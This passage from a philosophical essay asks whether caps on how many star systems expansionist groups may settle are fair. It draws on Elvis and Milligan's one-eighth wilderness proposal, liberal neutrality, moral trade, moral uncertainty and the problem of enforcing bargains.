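*How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* (Elvis and Milligan, 2019) proposes that humanity use no more than one-eighth of the Solar System's exploitable planets, moons, asteroids and comets while economic growth remains exponential. All of humanity, including later generations, would share that eighth. People could still visit and study the other seven-eighths, but could not treat them as a resource.

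Elvis and Milligan chose one-eighth because it leaves three doublings before everything is in use. People are bad at noticing exponential growth until it is far advanced. Hunters released two dozen rabbits in Australia in 1859, and within six years there were 22 million. Three doublings earlier, there would have been fewer than three million. The table uses their growth figures to show how much warning the one-eighth limit would give.

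| Annual growth | Growth over a century | Doubling time | Time from one-eighth to exhaustion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7-fold | 35 years | 105 years |
| 3.5% | 31-fold | 20 years | 60 years |
| 10% | almost 14,000-fold | 7.3 years | 22 years |

They apply the one-eighth limit to iron. The main asteroid belt contains roughly 10^18 tonnes of iron, and known reserves on Earth total 82 billion tonnes, so an eighth of the belt's iron is about 1.5 million times those reserves. A million-fold increase takes about twenty doublings. Iron production on Earth has doubled about every 20 years since 1800, and if mining in space grew at the same rate from today's level on Earth, it would approach the limit in about 400 years. People would then have 60 years to stop that growth before the belt's iron ran out.

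Going farther out would add little time. The Kuiper Belt, beyond Neptune, may contain ten times as much material, which at this rate would last about another 60 years. The far more distant Oort cloud of comets would add about 80 years.

A limit of one-sixteenth or one-thirty-second would give an earlier warning, but small errors in the estimated growth rate make a large difference over so many doublings. Elvis and Milligan fear that people would accuse the forecasters of raising a false alarm. They accept that reasonable people may prefer a somewhat different threshold. They would also let lighter use in one place offset heavier use in another, so that miners could use more than an eighth of one asteroid if they left more of others alone.

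"How much of the Solar System should we leave as wilderness?" argues that capping use at an eighth of the Solar System's resources isn't very demanding. Even if miners left the four largest asteroids alone, an eighth of the belt's iron would be enough for two million rings of girders around Earth's whole orbit. The paper concedes that the cap could become restrictive if people wanted a vast number of artificial habitats, which is what the settlers want. If the settlers can never leave the Solar System, they lose seven-eighths of the value they could create. If they can leave, and an eighth is enough to build their ships, the loss is negligible, because the Sun is only one of about 10^22 stars within reach.

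The cap may also be temporary. Elvis and Milligan say that people might reasonably set it aside once the economy is stable or they can reliably stop its growth. They leave open how much people could use after that. A patient group could therefore treat the cap as a long delay instead of a permanent loss, and the settlers are able to wait.

Their argument for the cap assumes only a duty to consider future generations, which they think people who base ethics on rights, consequences or virtues all tend to accept. Other proposals to protect the Solar System rest on more disputed values. *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?* (2025) describes some that say we have moral duties to planets and moons themselves, and that would ideally shield them from all influence from Earth. The settlers could accept the argument about future generations without changing their moral view, but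 to accept duties to lifeless moons they would have to give up the belief that only well-being matters.

### Three senses of discrimination

A rule can discriminate against a view by naming it. Switzerland's constitution excluded the Jesuits, a Catholic order known for its missions, from 1848 until voters removed the ban in 1973. A similar rule for space might forbid total utilitarians to hold more than 125 systems. The galaxy collector could still take all 1,000, so the neighbours could not plausibly claim that they only wanted to prevent crowding.

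A rule can also target a view without mentioning it. In 1987 a church that practised Santería, a religion whose worshippers sacrifice animals, announced plans to open in Hialeah, Florida. The city responded with ordinances against ritual slaughter. These named no religion, but they exempted so much that they applied to almost nothing except Santería sacrifice. The US Supreme Court unanimously struck them down in 1993. Neighbours who wanted the settlers to fail could likewise cap the number of stars anyone may use to support new people, but set no limit on stars used for other purposes.

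A rule may also burden one view more than others. In 1990 the US Supreme Court considered the case of two members of the Native American Church who had lost their jobs for taking peyote, a hallucinogenic cactus, in a ceremony. Oregon had then denied them unemployment benefits. The court ruled that the state could apply its general drug law to them even though the law burdened their religion. Congress thought this gave believers too little protection, and in 1993 it passed a statute requiring the government to show that any substantial burden on religious practice serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means.

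Political philosophers face the same problem when they ask whether a state should be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life. Supporters of neutrality see it as an extension of religious tolerance, as Arneson explains in *Liberal neutrality on the good*, but they disagree about what it requires. If only a policy's intentions matter, a government could establish an official church purely to strengthen its own authority and still count as neutral. If a policy must affect all ways of life equally, hardly any policy is neutral, since even basic freedoms make dull and unpopular ways of life harder to sustain.

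In *Liberal Neutrality*, Patten makes both objections and proposes that the state should accommodate rival ways of life equally. Suppose a town opens a public field to every team sport. Many people want to play softball, but too few want to play cricket to ever get a game together. The town has still treated both groups equally, because it gave them the same right to the field. If it taxed one group's equipment at 25% and the other's at 15%, it would treat them unequally, even if the tax didn't change how many people played.

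The neighbours can compare their cap to Patten's field example, because every group has the same right to hold 125 systems. The settlers can compare it to his example of a special tax on lacrosse. Anyone is free to take up lacrosse, so the tax doesn't single out a class of people, but it still seems unfair to those who love the game. Similarly, anyone is free to want a thousand stars, but the cap matters only to people who do.

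### Equal shares of what?

To choose between these comparisons, we need to know what the groups should have equal amounts of. Suppose the settlers divide the 1,000 systems with a single group of neighbours whose view is bounded with k = 10. If they split the systems equally, the settlers reach 50% of their maximum and the neighbours reach practically all of theirs. To give both the same share of their own maximum, we would solve

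R/1,000 = 1 − e^(−(1,000 − R)/10),

where R is the settlers' holding. The settlers would get about 966 systems and the neighbours about 34, and each group would reach 96.6% of its maximum.

The neighbours lose very little by the unequal division, which gives it some appeal. But if the neighbours converted to the settlers' view, they could claim 500 systems instead of 34, so this way of measuring fairness rewards people for becoming harder to satisfy. It also treats shrine-builders the same as settlers if their satisfaction grows in proportion to the number of systems they hold, because it depends only on how a group's satisfaction grows and not on what the group wants the stars for.

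Egalitarian philosophers have argued about the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Rawls imagined one person who is content with milk, bread and beans, and another who is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. If justice required equal satisfaction, society would have to give the second person a larger income. Rawls thought this absurd and held that people should adjust their aims to what a fair share of resources allows.

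Dworkin agreed that people should be equal in resources. On his view, people are not owed extra resources for tastes they are glad to have, although a craving that someone wishes to be rid of may count as a handicap. The settlers are glad to care about future people and would refuse a pill that made them stop caring, so Dworkin's test gives them no claim to extra stars.

Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, objected that this penalises people for expensive tastes they are not responsible for having. He thought egalitarians should distinguish between choice and bad luck. Arneson had similarly proposed equal opportunity for welfare, so that nobody has to make up for losses others choose to bring on themselves. These proposals help the settlers only if they didn't choose their view. Someone who grew up with it or found the arguments for it compelling may be unable to drop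 it at will, but it would be odd for her to call her deepest convictions bad luck.

The philosopher Thomas Scanlon pointed out that a man might be willing to go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. That doesn't give him as strong a claim to other people's help with the monument as he would have to their help in getting enough to eat. Scanlon weighs an interest by how important it is by standards that other people can share, and the strength of the man's desire doesn't settle that. By this standard, the neighbours' need for somewhere to live outweighs the settlers' desire for a thousandth system.

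Cohen's later position is more favourable to the settlers. Knight (2009) explains in *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment* that Cohen stopped treating all chosen disadvantages alike and made an exception for expensive tastes that rest on a judgement about what is valuable. A moral view is the clearest case of such a judgement. If the exception applies to moral views, the settlers have some claim to compensation for the disadvantage their conscience causes them. But so does every other group that sincerely believes it should expand throughout space, and nobody can compensate them all with the same stars.

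The wine lover also differs from the settlers because he wants other people to pay for his tastes, while they ask only for permission to use stars that nobody owns. An argument against buying him wine with public money doesn't justify banning wine. Similarly, the debate about expensive tastes supports limiting the settlers to a fair share, but not leaving the remaining systems empty when nobody else wants them.

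### The settlers' best argument

Forethought observes that under majority rule, a majority could forbid things that it doesn't especially value but that a minority values highly. In the example, a cap of 125 leaves the neighbours with all but a few millionths of their maximum, while the settlers lose seven-eighths of theirs. Because the neighbours give up almost nothing by voting for the cap, they have little reason to check whether they need it.

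Neighbours with k = 10 have almost everything they want once they hold 50 systems, so a cap anywhere above that hardly affects them. If they cared about the rule for its own sake, they might also accept a limit of ten systems. If they would support the cap only at a level where they give up almost nothing, the settlers have some reason to doubt that the neighbours are sharing a burden.

The settlers also object to the reason for the cap. Suppose the neighbours say that 125 systems are enough for anyone. This is true on a bounded view with a small k and false on a linear view. Anyone who bases a law on this claim takes a side in the moral disagreement between the two groups, even though the law mentions neither group and treats every system alike.

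Rawls gives the settlers some support. In *Justice As Fairness* (1985), he argued that no general moral conception can provide a publicly recognised basis for justice in a modern democracy, because citizens hold too many conflicting ideas of the good. The neighbours therefore can't justify their cap simply by asserting that more isn't better, and the settlers can't justify demanding all 1,000 systems by claiming that this would produce the most happiness.

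### Rawls on ways of life that lose out

In his 1975 essay "Fairness to Goodness", Rawls is less sympathetic to complaints about unequal burdens. Thomas Nagel had objected that Rawls's method of choosing principles of justice favoured individualists, who most want to follow their own path without interference. Rawls answered that just institutions don't have to give every way of life an equal chance of success. A religion that can survive only by controlling the state and suppressing its rivals will die out in a society with equal freedom, but this doesn't show that the society was unfair to it.

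Rawls returned to the charge of bias in *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good* (1988), where he accepted that no society has room for every way of life and that people may regret some of the losses.

Rawls's argument is a good answer to an imperialist, who needs power over other people, but a weaker one to the settlers, who can succeed without controlling anyone. The religion in his example dies out because people are free to leave it or ignore it. The cap, however, forbids the settlers to expand past it, so the neighbours still have to explain why the ban is fair. But Rawls's argument does show that the settlers can't prove discrimination merely by pointing out that they lose more.

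### The utility monster

Nozick's utility monster, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, is a being that gains far more happiness from whatever it consumes than other people lose by giving it up. Utilitarianism seems to imply that everyone should sacrifice themselves to the monster. The settlers can seem rather like the monster because they gain much more from an extra system than their neighbours do. When both groups hold 125 systems, one more would bring the settlers another thousandth of the way to their maximum, but it would bring the neighbours only about 1/2,800 as far towards theirs.

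But the resemblance depends on how we compare the two groups. Suppose a planner gives each system to whichever group would advance furthest toward its own maximum. Each group of neighbours with k = 10 would then have a better claim than the settlers to its first 46 systems. With twenty such groups, the settlers would receive about 80 systems, fewer than the cap allows them. The settlers become a utility monster only if the planner adds up well-being directly, as the settlers do, and they can produce more of it from each system than anyone else can.

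Unlike the monster, the settlers wouldn't enjoy most of the benefits themselves, so it would be unfair to call them greedy. The happiness would belong to the people who lived on the new worlds, who don't exist yet. Narveson would deny that anyone bears a burden if these people never exist, while a total utilitarian would count their absence as an enormous loss. If the rule-makers did the same, they would be deciding a dispute between moral views by adopting the settlers' answer.

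Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice*, rejected the idea that a larger sum of advantages for many can justify imposing sacrifices on a few. This principle protects neighbours whom the settlers might otherwise push aside for the sake of billions of future people. It also protects the settlers if they are the minority, but only against losing something that justice entitles them to. Freedom of worship is plausibly one such entitlement, but a right to an eighth of the sky is harder to establish, and a right to all of it is harder still.

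### What happens without a limit

The settlers count a cap of 125 systems as a loss of 875 because they compare it with taking every system. But taking every system would leave their neighbours with nothing, and even taking 990 before the neighbours set out would limit the neighbours to 63% of their maximum. Compared with an equal division among eight groups, the cap takes nothing from the settlers.

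Groups that know there is no limit on expansion also have to hurry. Some might prefer to settle slowly, or to put off the decision for several centuries, but they could lose the chance if others are already settling everywhere. A rule that slows everyone down can therefore protect the slower groups' way of life, while having no rule protects the plans of those who want to expand quickly. Latecomers may also have no representatives when the first groups draw up the rules. Elvis and Milligan make a similar case for people born centuries from now, who might inherit an economy that depends on growth and have no resources left to sustain it.

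This justifies reserving some systems for others, but not necessarily a cap of 125. Suppose the settlers have seven neighbours, each with k = 10. If each neighbour receives 50 systems, all seven come close to their maximum and together use 350, leaving 650 for the settlers. To defend a lower limit, the neighbours would need a reason besides their own needs, such as likely newcomers, the danger of one group becoming too powerful, or uncertainty about what they will want later. These are serious reasons. The danger of a dominant neighbour may be the most serious, since a group with 650 systems might not keep its promise to leave the other 350 alone.

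### Which limits are fair

A non-encroachment rule is the easiest limit to defend against the complaint of discrimination. It stops imperialists from doing what they most want, but other people have a claim not to become their subjects. Patten would exclude imperialist views from neutral treatment altogether. A person who demands a fair opportunity to live by his own values can't consistently demand a policy that denies it to others. Cohen agrees with Rawls that the pleasure of dominating people gives nobody a claim of justice. The rule is less fair where the first arrivals have taken nearly everything, because it protects their advantage as firmly as it protects anyone's home. It therefore needs to be combined with a fair way of dividing unclaimed systems.

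The settlers also have little reason to complain about a temporary rate limit that applies to everybody, especially if it gives people time to make settlement safer. The limit would become unfair if the neighbours exempted themselves or kept extending it with no intention of ever letting the settlers go.

Limiting the rate or extent of conversions is unfair because it would stop a willing adult from joining a religion on the grounds that other people had joined before her. Patten thinks policies that deny people a fair opportunity to fulfil their religious commitments are especially harmful, and that a state should adopt them only as the least burdensome way to achieve a compelling goal. A state worried about bribery or threats can forbid those without limiting the number of converts.

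A cap on the number of star systems a group may hold is fair if it gives each group its share of something that others also need, or if it prevents a danger that weaker rules can't prevent. Elvis and Milligan give a reason of this kind for their proposed cap and specify when it should end. A cap would be fairer still if groups could exchange their shares, since neighbours who wanted only 50 systems could offer the rest of their share to the settlers.

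A permanent ban on using the other 875 systems is the hardest limit to defend. The neighbours might show that latecomers will need those systems, or that the settlers would become dangerous if they took more. If they can't, their case depends on the belief that 125 systems are enough for anyone, and the settlers are right to say that this is a moral view they don't share.

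## Whether expansionist views can accept limits on their own terms

The settlers can deny that 125 systems are enough for anyone and still agree to leave some stars alone. They might agree in exchange for something they value more, because they doubt their own moral view, or because they believe some rules hold even when breaking them would create more happy lives. But a reason that persuades them while they are weak may not persuade them once they are strong enough to take everything.

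### Paying for stars

*Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) defines moral trade as exchange made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In one example, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against a gun control bill, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. An onlooker points out that their gifts will cancel out, so they agree to give the $2,000 to Oxfam, which they both think well of. Each judges this outcome to be better than the original plan, and neither has changed their mind about guns.

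The settlers could gain much more from a trade with neighbours whose view is bounded with k = 10. Suppose the two groups would otherwise divide 1,000 systems equally. If the neighbours kept 50 systems and gave the settlers the other 450, the neighbours would fall from practically 100% of their maximum to 99.3%, while the settlers would rise from 50% of theirs to 95%.

The neighbours would still be slightly worse off, so they have no reason to agree unless the settlers offer something in return. Protection might be enough. Suppose the neighbours face a 1% risk of a disaster that would destroy everything they have, and the settlers can reduce it to 0.1%. The neighbours can expect 99.2% of their maximum with 50 systems and protection, compared with 99% with 500 systems and no protection. Forethought lists other differences that make trade possible. One group may care especially about nearby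 stars or want its resources soon, while another doesn't care about location and is willing to wait.

The gains also depend on what would happen without a deal. If the groups would otherwise fight, with an equal chance of winning all 1,000 systems, each could expect only 50% of its maximum. Both would then prefer a deal that gives the neighbours 50 systems and the other group 950, without any further compensation. The neighbours should even prefer 50 systems for certain to a 99% chance of winning all 1,000.

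Ord thinks trust is the main practical obstacle to moral trade. Each side has to know that the other is keeping its promise and wouldn't have done the same thing for nothing. The settlers would be foolish to pay for 450 systems that the neighbours were never going to use. Payment can also reward bad behaviour. Ord imagines someone who thinks animals don't matter and starts eating meat hoping that others will pay him to stop. The neighbours could similarly claim stars they don't want in order to sell them.

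A trade improves the world only by the standards of the people who make it. People who give priority to preventing suffering might regard the settlers' 950 systems as a catastrophe, and those who want space left wild would lose however the stars were divided.

### Bostrom's preserve

Forethought's proposal to give the Milky Way to people with common-sense values and the other galaxies to total utilitarians resembles one that Bostrom made in *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom imagined a machine far more intelligent than humans that always does what is morally right, and supposed that the right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. It might then turn the accessible universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Human brains are not the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so everyone would probably die.

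Bostrom preferred to leave a small preserve, such as the Milky Way, where people and animals could thrive for billions of years. A hundred billion other galaxies could still be devoted to producing pleasure, so the good achieved would be nearly as great "in fractional terms". He thought someone could choose this and still place great weight on morality.

Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve but denies that a person who acts on it is giving morality much weight. The choice affects only what happens in the Milky Way, where keeping the preserve might mean 10^24 thriving beings instead of 10^45 even happier ones. He compares Bostrom's appeal to the small fraction involved with excusing a murder on the grounds that more than seven billion other people are still alive.

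This is a good objection to a total utilitarian whom nobody can stop, like the one Haggstrom imagines writing the last piece of the machine's program, because her theory values the number of lives and not the fraction of the achievable maximum. But a total utilitarian who might still fail does have a reason to care about fractions. If 20 billion galaxies are within reach, she should give one up whenever this raises her chance of getting the rest by more than about one in 20 billion. Almost any risk that other people will resist her is larger than that.

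In *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, Baum and Owe (2022) develop the idea into a general scheme that preserves Earth and some region around it for existing forms of life, and devotes the rest of the accessible universe to producing as much moral value as possible. They leave open how large the preserve should be and which values should govern the rest. They find earlier versions in fiction, including Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* (1997), where biological and enhanced humans keep Earth while disembodied minds run on hardware elsewhere in the Solar System.

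Baum and Owe argue that the scheme could prevent a war over what to do with the universe. They also see it as a hedge, because a machine told to maximise happiness might fill space with smiley faces, leaving the preserve as the only thing of value.

Preserving a galaxy as insurance is worth much more to the neighbours than to the settlers. On a linear view, it is worthwhile only if the preserved galaxy is better on average than one the machine tries to optimise. Suppose an ordinary civilisation produces a thousandth as much well-being as a successful attempt, and a failed attempt produces nothing. The settlers should then preserve a galaxy only if the attempt is more than 99.9% likely to fail. On a bounded view, one good galaxy may provide nearly all the value possible, so even a small chance of failure justifies preserving one.

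Baum and Owe admit that they can't definitively refute someone who wants to optimise Earth too. They also consider dividing the optimised region among factions so that each can pursue its own values in its share.

### Two groups that both want everything

Dividing resources creates little additional value if every faction values them linearly. However the settlers and the shrine-builders divide 1,000 systems, the percentages of their maximum value that they achieve add up to 100%, so one side's gain is the other's loss. Both can still benefit from avoiding a wasteful race, but any further mutual gain requires a use of resources that serves both aims.

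Suppose a system full of inhabited shrines gives each group a fraction h of the value it would get from a system devoted entirely to its own aim. If the two groups use all 1,000 systems this way, each gets h of its maximum. An equal division would give each group half its maximum, so sharing is better only if h is above one half. If h is 80%, each group gains 30 percentage points by sharing, but if h is 40%, both would do better to divide the systems and build separately.

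In Forethought's example, a society of very blissful and very wise people could satisfy both those who value only bliss and those who care mainly about wisdom. But Forethought doubts that many such compromises are available to linear views, because each view's most efficient way to produce value is probably very specific. If the settlers' ideal is a tightly packed computer running happy minds, every shrine takes up material that could have supported more happy minds.

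Groups with similar aims may find trade even harder. In another of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob both care about worship but have different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob would probably each gain more by trading with Claudia than with each other, since no act of worship can serve both gods. Two groups of total utilitarians who disagree about which experiences are best might have the same problem.

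The settlers would get only part of what the neighbours give up, because they must share it with other insatiable groups. Forethought's rough guess is that altruists may be about ten times as common among people with linear preferences as in the whole population. If one person in a hundred is an altruist of the relevant kind, then about one in ten people with linear preferences would be. If the neighbours released 950 systems and the people with linear preferences divided them equally, the altruists would get 95.

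Forethought notes that the timing of a bargain matters, because great wealth makes people's insatiable wants more prominent. The settlers may therefore do better to bargain early with neighbours who would accept 50 systems today but might want 500 later.

### Threats

A group can also profit from its rivals' values by making threats. The shrine-builders don't care about suffering, so they could threaten to fill ten systems with miserable people unless the settlers give them more stars. If a miserable system is as bad as ten happy ones are good, the settlers would lose the equivalent of 100 happy systems if the shrine-builders carried out the threat. The settlers therefore have a reason to pay any smaller ransom, though paying may encourage further threats. Both sides of a trade can be glad that they met, but Forethought observes that a victim of extortion will probably think the world worse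 than if the other party had never existed, whether or not she gives in.

Threats can easily cancel the gains from trade. The division into 50 and 950 gained the settlers 450 systems. If people later used 50 of the 1,000 systems to carry out threats, the settlers would consider the misery there as bad as losing 500 happy systems. A few terrible systems would also make the outcome much worse on bounded views that limit good and bad separately.

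Forethought adds that people with good values may be less willing to make threats themselves. They could then lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

The settlers could try to remove the incentive to make threats by refusing every demand. This works only if the shrine-builders believe them, and a total utilitarian who faces a credible threat seems to have every reason to give in. A law against threats might help, but Forethought isn't sure that all sides would accept one or that it would last. It thinks that preventing threats deserves great effort, even if that means some sacrifice. If people do prevent them, trade could bring about a mostly great future by the standards of the bounded views Forethought considers, but that future might still fall well short by the standards of linear views.

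### Doubting one's own view

Settlers who aren't certain that total utilitarianism is true might seem to have a reason for moderation. The most popular method for handling moral doubt treats it like doubt about facts. A person multiplies the value that each theory gives an option by her credence in that theory (how likely she thinks it is to be true), adds up the results, and chooses the option with the highest expected value.

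Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, show that this method tends to favour expansion. In their example, people could settle 100,000 planets for 200,000 years each, with a tenth of Earth's population and half its quality of life on each planet. To pay for this, people now alive would accept a 10% lower quality of life for a century. Let one unit be the well-being of Earth's population over a century. On the total view, settlement would gain

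100,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 10^7 units,

since 200,000 years is 2,000 centuries. The cost is 0.1 units, so the gain is 100 million times as large. Someone who is nearly certain that only existing people matter should therefore support settlement if she gives the total view a credence of more than about one in 100 million.

The neighbours' uncertainty thus gives them a reason to expand, while the settlers' uncertainty gives them almost no reason to stop. Under the total view, the stakes keep rising as the possible population grows. The stakes are limited under the average, variable-value and person-affecting views, which may count against settlement, so the total view outweighs them once the possible population is large enough.

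The exact figure depends on how the person compares value across theories. Greaves and Ord assume here that the two theories agree about the value of helping someone who already exists and disagree only about who else counts. If she instead puts the theories on a common scale by matching the spread of values each assigns, the total view dominates much less easily, and only on some versions of this approach.

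Critical-level views also grow in importance with the population. Together, a 40% credence in the total view and a 10% credence in a view with critical level α have the same effect as a 50% credence in a view with critical level α/5. If the new lives would be mediocre, someone with enough credence in high critical levels should oppose settlement.

Views that give extra weight to suffering can resist in the same way. The colony of nine people at 8 and one at −10 was a gain of 62 on the total view and a loss of 28 on a view that counts suffering ten times as heavily. Suppose someone divides her credence between these two views. If a unit of happiness has the same value on both, she should oppose the colony when her credence in the second view is above 62/90, or 69%. If instead a unit of suffering is equally bad on both, the loss shrinks to 2.8 and the threshold rises to 96%. Neither threshold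 depends on the number of colonies.

Greaves and Ord have some sympathy with readers who reject the method because the total view dominates under it. A person can reject this method and still weigh theories against one another.

### Giving each theory a share

Bostrom (2009), who had been working on the problem with Ord, proposed imagining a parliament to which each moral theory sends delegates in proportion to its probability. He said the metaphor was probably not exactly correct. Newberry and Ord (2021) develop it in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, using a voting rule that gives each option a chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. A theory with 1% of the delegates can't determine the result merely because the stakes are enormous under that theory.

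Greaves and Cotton-Barratt made the bargaining more precise in 2019, as explained by Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*. They treat the theories as negotiators whose influence depends on the person's credence in them, and apply a standard solution from bargaining theory. Suppose a person has credence w in a linear view and 1 − w in a bounded view with k = 10, and each view would get nothing without an agreement. If R is the number of systems that go to the linear view, the solution is the R that maximises

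(R/1,000)^w × (1 − e^(−(1,000 − R)/10))^(1 − w).

| Credence in the linear view | Systems for the linear view | Systems for the bounded view | Share of its maximum that the bounded view reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 954 | 46 | 99.0% |
| 10% | 933 | 67 | 99.9% |
| 1% | 909 | 91 | 99.99% |

Even at 1% credence in the linear view, most of the stars go to it, because they add little value on the bounded view. The bargain limits how far the linear view can override the bounded one, but it doesn't keep the linear view's share of the stars small. Maximising expected value gives almost the same division if the person puts both views on a scale from 0 to 1, so the common scale mainly protects the bounded view in this case.

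Bargaining also requires specifying what each theory would get if they failed to agree. Lloyd reports that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt didn't settle on an answer, since the theories aren't really negotiating. They considered a lottery whose winner decides everything, each theory's worst outcome, and the result of doing nothing. They tentatively preferred maximising expected value to bargaining.

Lloyd's own proposal divides a person's resources among moral theories in proportion to her credence in each, and then allows trades between them. In his main example, an investment banker has 60% credence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40% in one that favours helping future generations, so she divides her donations 60 to 40. Someone with 1% credence in total utilitarianism would start by assigning it ten of 1,000 systems. Its share could grow only through trades that were also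 improvements according to the other theories.

Without trade, dividing resources like this can be wasteful. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, imagine that Jane is torn between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, which opposes having children. If she gives half her savings to a fertility charity and half to a contraception charity, the gifts cancel out. Both theories rank spending the money on malaria nets above spending it on nothing, so Kaczmarek and colleagues propose that the theories bargain, as Rebecca and Christopher did. They say their approach dissolves the problem of "fanaticism".

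Some choices can't be divided. Kaczmarek and colleagues use the example of pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two strangers, which nobody can do partially. Launching probes that will copy themselves until they fill every galaxy may also be indivisible, unless the builders can make the probes stop at a boundary.

These methods restrain only people who are unsure which moral theory is right. A fully convinced total utilitarian would give every seat in the parliament to total utilitarianism. Someone may also be unsure which method to use, and if she settles that question by maximising expected value, the theories with the highest stakes may regain their influence.

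### Rules for a utilitarian

A utilitarian can be sure what is good and still doubt that she should always try to produce as much of it as possible. Greaves and Ord point out that the total view only ranks outcomes. It leaves open whether people must bring about the best one, may stop at a good enough one, or must respect constraints on how they act.

Rule consequentialists judge acts by rules and rules by their results. Brad Hooker's *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000) argues, roughly, that an act is wrong if it is forbidden by the set of rules that would have the best expected results if nearly everyone accepted them. If everyone accepted a rule to take whatever they could, the settlers and their rivals would waste stars on racing and fighting. The best rules would probably require people to keep agreements and leave alone what others hold. They might also require people to delay settlement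 until it was safe.

A rule consequentialist has a reason to accept limits that make expansion more orderly, but a permanent cap is much harder for her to justify. If she measures results by total well-being, a rule that leaves most galaxies empty forever looks terrible unless there is no other way to prevent some great danger.

Her commitment to the rules can also be challenged. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart accused people who follow a rule when breaking it would do more good of "rule worship". If they revise the rule to allow every beneficial exception, they are again judging each act separately. Hooker avoids this by basing rightness on a code that people could realistically learn and accept. But his code also includes a duty to prevent disasters, even by breaking other rules, and a total utilitarian might regard 20 billion empty galaxies as a disaster.

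Side constraints restrict what a person may do in pursuit of her goals. Nozick used the term for rights that nobody may violate, even to prevent more violations of the same kind. Suppose the settlers accept constraints against stealing, lying and breaking promises. If others already hold 900 of the 1,000 systems, the settlers will leave those alone but still want the remaining 100. Their view remains expansionist, although their neighbours have much less to fear from it.

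The constraint has to be strong because the stakes are so large. Many people think promises are binding unless breaking one would save enough lives. If "enough" means a billion, and the settlers count future lives as they count present ones, then even by Bostrom's estimate for biological humans, they would be justified in breaking a promise to avoid a delay of a thousandth of a second. A constraint with any ordinary threshold provides almost no protection against someone who expects to fill the universe. It must either be absolute or give much less weight to lives nobody has yet created.

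The limit must also cover what the settlers get others to do. Ord notes that a person might think she may not lie to prevent suffering but may persuade someone else to lie for that purpose. Settlers who reasoned this way about theft could pay the shrine-builders to seize systems for them.

Constraints can also benefit a group by its own standards. Ord suggests that people who rigidly refuse to lie or break promises may find it easier to trade, since others can trust them. The settlers could gain 450 systems by being people the neighbours are willing to deal with.

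### Keeping the bargain

Ord observes that this kind of trust is especially hard for consequentialists to earn. Most forms of consequentialism imply that a person should take what she was promised and not keep her side of a deal if nobody can enforce it and breaking it won't harm her reputation. The neighbours know this, so settlers who intend to behave this way may never get a deal. The settlers therefore have a reason to make themselves trustworthy, but if they could later undo that change safely, their theory would imply that they should.

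Rawls used the term "modus vivendi" for an agreement that each side accepts only as a means to its own ends. He contrasted it with an overlapping consensus, in which people with different views cooperate "for the right reasons". His example of a modus vivendi was religious toleration in the sixteenth century, when Catholics and Protestants each thought a ruler should suppress heresy and would have abandoned toleration once they were dominant. The Catholic bishops who later based religious freedom on human nature gave a reason that still applies where Catholics are in the majority. Settlers who regard promises as binding can likewise accept a limit for a reason that would still apply if they became strong enough to ignore it.

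Settlers without such a principle would decide by the odds of winning. Suppose they hold 950 systems and could attack their neighbours, who hold 50, but would lose everything if the attack failed. Winning would leave them with 1,000 systems, so they gain on average only if the chance of success is above 95%. If each group held 500, any chance above 50% would be enough. If the settlers hold all but one of 20 billion galaxies, they should attack only if the chance of failure is below about one in 20 billion.

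The generous deal therefore gives an insatiable group much more to lose. Even a certain victory isn't worthwhile if the fighting would destroy more than 50 of the 1,000 systems, because the settlers would end up with fewer than the 950 they have now. But holding 950 systems may also give them overwhelming strength. If they would lose only ten systems in a failed attack, they should attack whenever the chance of success is above one in six.

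The neighbours should also negotiate before the settlers are strong. Settlers with a 99% chance of winning a costless war for all 1,000 systems would accept no fewer than 990, leaving the neighbours ten, worth 63% of their maximum. At 99.9%, the settlers would leave them one system, worth less than 10%.

Enforceable contracts can change these incentives. Ord suggests that each party could deposit money with a third party and forfeit it for cheating. Suppose the settlers could secretly take 50 systems, with a one in ten chance of being caught and having to return them. Their average gain from cheating is 45 systems. They would lose the deposit only one time in ten, so it would have to be worth more than 450 systems to deter them. Repeated dealing also helps if each side can check on the other and stop cooperating. The neighbours could hand over their 450 systems in stages, although the settlers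 would have less reason to keep the agreement once they had received the last one.

Forethought expects that superintelligent AI could make "iron-clad contracts" possible. The settlers and neighbours might, for instance, jointly build machines that carry out the agreement whatever either side later wants. Such machines would have to be strong enough to stop the settlers, so an error in their design could endanger everyone. They could also bind people to a division that both sides came to regret. A clause allowing changes would reduce that second risk, but the stronger party could exploit it.

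A balance of power doesn't require shared principles or a trusted enforcer, but it can tie up a lot of resources in defence. Neighbours who feared betrayal might keep 300 systems, using 50 for their own way of life and holding the other 250 for defence. The settlers would then reach 70% of their maximum instead of the 95% they could have reached if their neighbours could trust them. The balance can also fail if one side grows faster or invents a better weapon. If a group values growth itself, even a stable balance may only determine where it grows.

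Principled acceptance would save those 250 systems if the neighbours could be sure it was sincere. But settlers who planned to break the deal would have reason to profess the same principles, and the descendants of sincere settlers might not share them. The neighbours could rely on principle more safely if they also ensured that any attack on their preserve would put much of the settlers' own territory at risk. Over very long periods, the expansion of the universe will isolate distant groups of galaxies from one another, which will make this deterrent unnecessary between them.
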